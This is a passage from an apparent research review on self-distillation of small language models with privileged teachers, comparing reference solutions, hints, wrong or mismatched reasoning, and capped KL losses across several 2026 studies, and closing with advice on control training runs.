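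Qwen3-1.7B gained 1.8 points on the test problems when trained without a reference and 3.1 when trained with a clean written solution. This 1.3-point difference is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the six versions tested. In SmolLM3-3B, the full reasoning added 2.0 points halfway through training, but by the end all versions had fallen below the untrained model. Replacing the right reference with one from another problem lowered Qwen's score by about two points, which suggests that the reference's content matters a little. Each of these last two comparisons used a single training run.

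The kind of answers the student wrote during training mattered more. When Zhang, Chow and colleagues had it write long answers in thinking mode instead of short direct ones, training with the same teacher and references made both models worse instead of better.

More detail in the reference did not reliably help either. *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared full solutions, about 657 tokens long, with hints of 18 to 39 tokens that named a strategy, a way to frame the problem or just its category. The best hint beat the full solution by 1.4 points for the 4B model and 1.6 points for the 8B model, but not for the 1.7B model. The final answer alone came within 0.2 points of the full solution at the two larger sizes. Over three training runs, the category hint's advantage averaged 1.0 point at 4B and 0.5 at 8B. The paper did not include a student trained without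 any hint, so we can't tell from its results how much of the total gain required one.

### Evidence that the content matters

In *On-Policy Self-Distillation Does Not Require Verified Privileged Information*, Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026) gave the teacher a larger model's reasoning, which ended in either a right or a wrong answer. On text problems, either kind raised the student's accuracy by 1.95 points. On problems with images, reasoning that ended in a right answer raised it by 3.7 points, and reasoning that ended in a wrong answer raised it by 3.0. Training the student to reproduce the same texts word for word raised accuracy on image problems by only 2.1 and 0.9 points, respectively.

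Most of the improvement on image problems came from the ones that the larger model had solved but the student initially had not. On these, the student gained 11.8 points with right reasoning and 11.1 with wrong reasoning. It gained nothing on problems that both models could already solve. A general change of style would not obviously produce this pattern.

Radevski and colleagues also measured how strongly different texts pull the student, and in what direction, before any training. On image problems, right and wrong reasoning about the same problem pulled about equally hard and in similar directions. Reasoning about a different problem pulled about a quarter as hard and in a largely different direction. On text problems, reasoning about a different problem pulled half as hard, which they attribute partly to the teacher's thinking mode.

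They chose problems that the larger model could sometimes solve, so the wrong reasoning was probably wrong only near the end. Also, 69% of the student's practice answers hit the length limit before stating a result, so a wrong final answer could do little harm. The results suggest that a teacher can use unchecked reasoning, as long as it concerns the right problem and is mostly sound. The study did not train a student on reasoning from other problems, so it has no direct counterpart to Ichihara and colleagues' experiment.

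### Moving away from the teacher

The most radical position is that the student improves by becoming less like its teacher. In *Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) first trained students with the plain forward KL and with thinking mode off. The students moved closer to the teacher and got worse. Qwen3-1.7B's score on AIME 2024 fell from 14.8% to 9.4%, and its answers shrank from 3,900 tokens to 2,500. As with the zoom tool, a teacher that has the solution doesn't need to explore or check its work, so a student that copies it stops doing so.

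Many successful runs used a different loss, which caps the contribution of each possible token. He and colleagues prove that the cap changes the target. Suppose the next word is either "wait" or "so". The student gives them probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, and the teacher 0.1 and 0.9. The contributions to the forward KL are

$$0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.3} = -0.11 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.7} = 0.23.$$

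A very low cap on the second removes its influence on training, and what remains rewards the student for giving "wait" more probability. By their formula, the effective target for "wait" is $0.1 + 0.9\times 0.3 = 0.37$, so training raises the student's probability from 0.3 even though the teacher's is 0.1.

With the capped loss, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 26% to 50%, its answers more than doubled in length, and it moved further from the teacher. He and colleagues then built a loss that deliberately pushes the student away from the teacher, and the 8B model reached 73%. With solutions to unrelated problems, it still reached 71.5%. When training ran too long, answers reached the 32,000-token limit before finishing, and in the strongest version accuracy fell to zero.

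These gains are real, but they largely restore an ability that the researchers had switched off. In Tian and colleagues' baseline, the untrained 8B model scores about 75% on the same competition with thinking mode on. The evidence supports He and colleagues' view that a privileged teacher can act as a switch for longer reasoning, but it does not show that such teachers never pass on knowledge. The reversal also depends on the cap, which was one ten-millionth in their runs. Zhang, Chow and colleagues used 0.05, which leaves many small disagreements uncapped, so the reversal was probably weaker there.

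Words like "wait" may not explain longer reasoning, either. Zhang, Chow and colleagues found that every reference made the teacher less likely to use such words. When they excluded those words from the loss, the student used them about as often as before and was no more accurate.

### Maths solutions and hidden facts

These results fit the split of the loss better than they first seem to. A student can't learn the details of a solution it will never see, unless they follow from the problem, but it can learn habits that suit many problems and depend little on which solution the teacher had.

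A maths solution is also an unusual kind of privileged information because the problem determines the answer. A student that reasons for longer can therefore work out what the teacher was told, much as LEAP recovers the crop by zooming. The prompt doesn't determine a patient's diagnosis or a user's unstated preference. Nobody in this dispute tested that kind of information, so we can't assume that swapped information would work as well as the right information there, as it did with maths solutions.

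A team that plans to collect solutions or expert notes for a teacher can test whether they help with two extra training runs, one in which the teacher gets no notes and one in which it gets notes from a different case. All three students should use the same thinking mode, loss and number of training steps, and the team should also test the untrained model with thinking mode on and off. If the student whose teacher had the right notes does no better than the other two, collecting more notes is unlikely to help.
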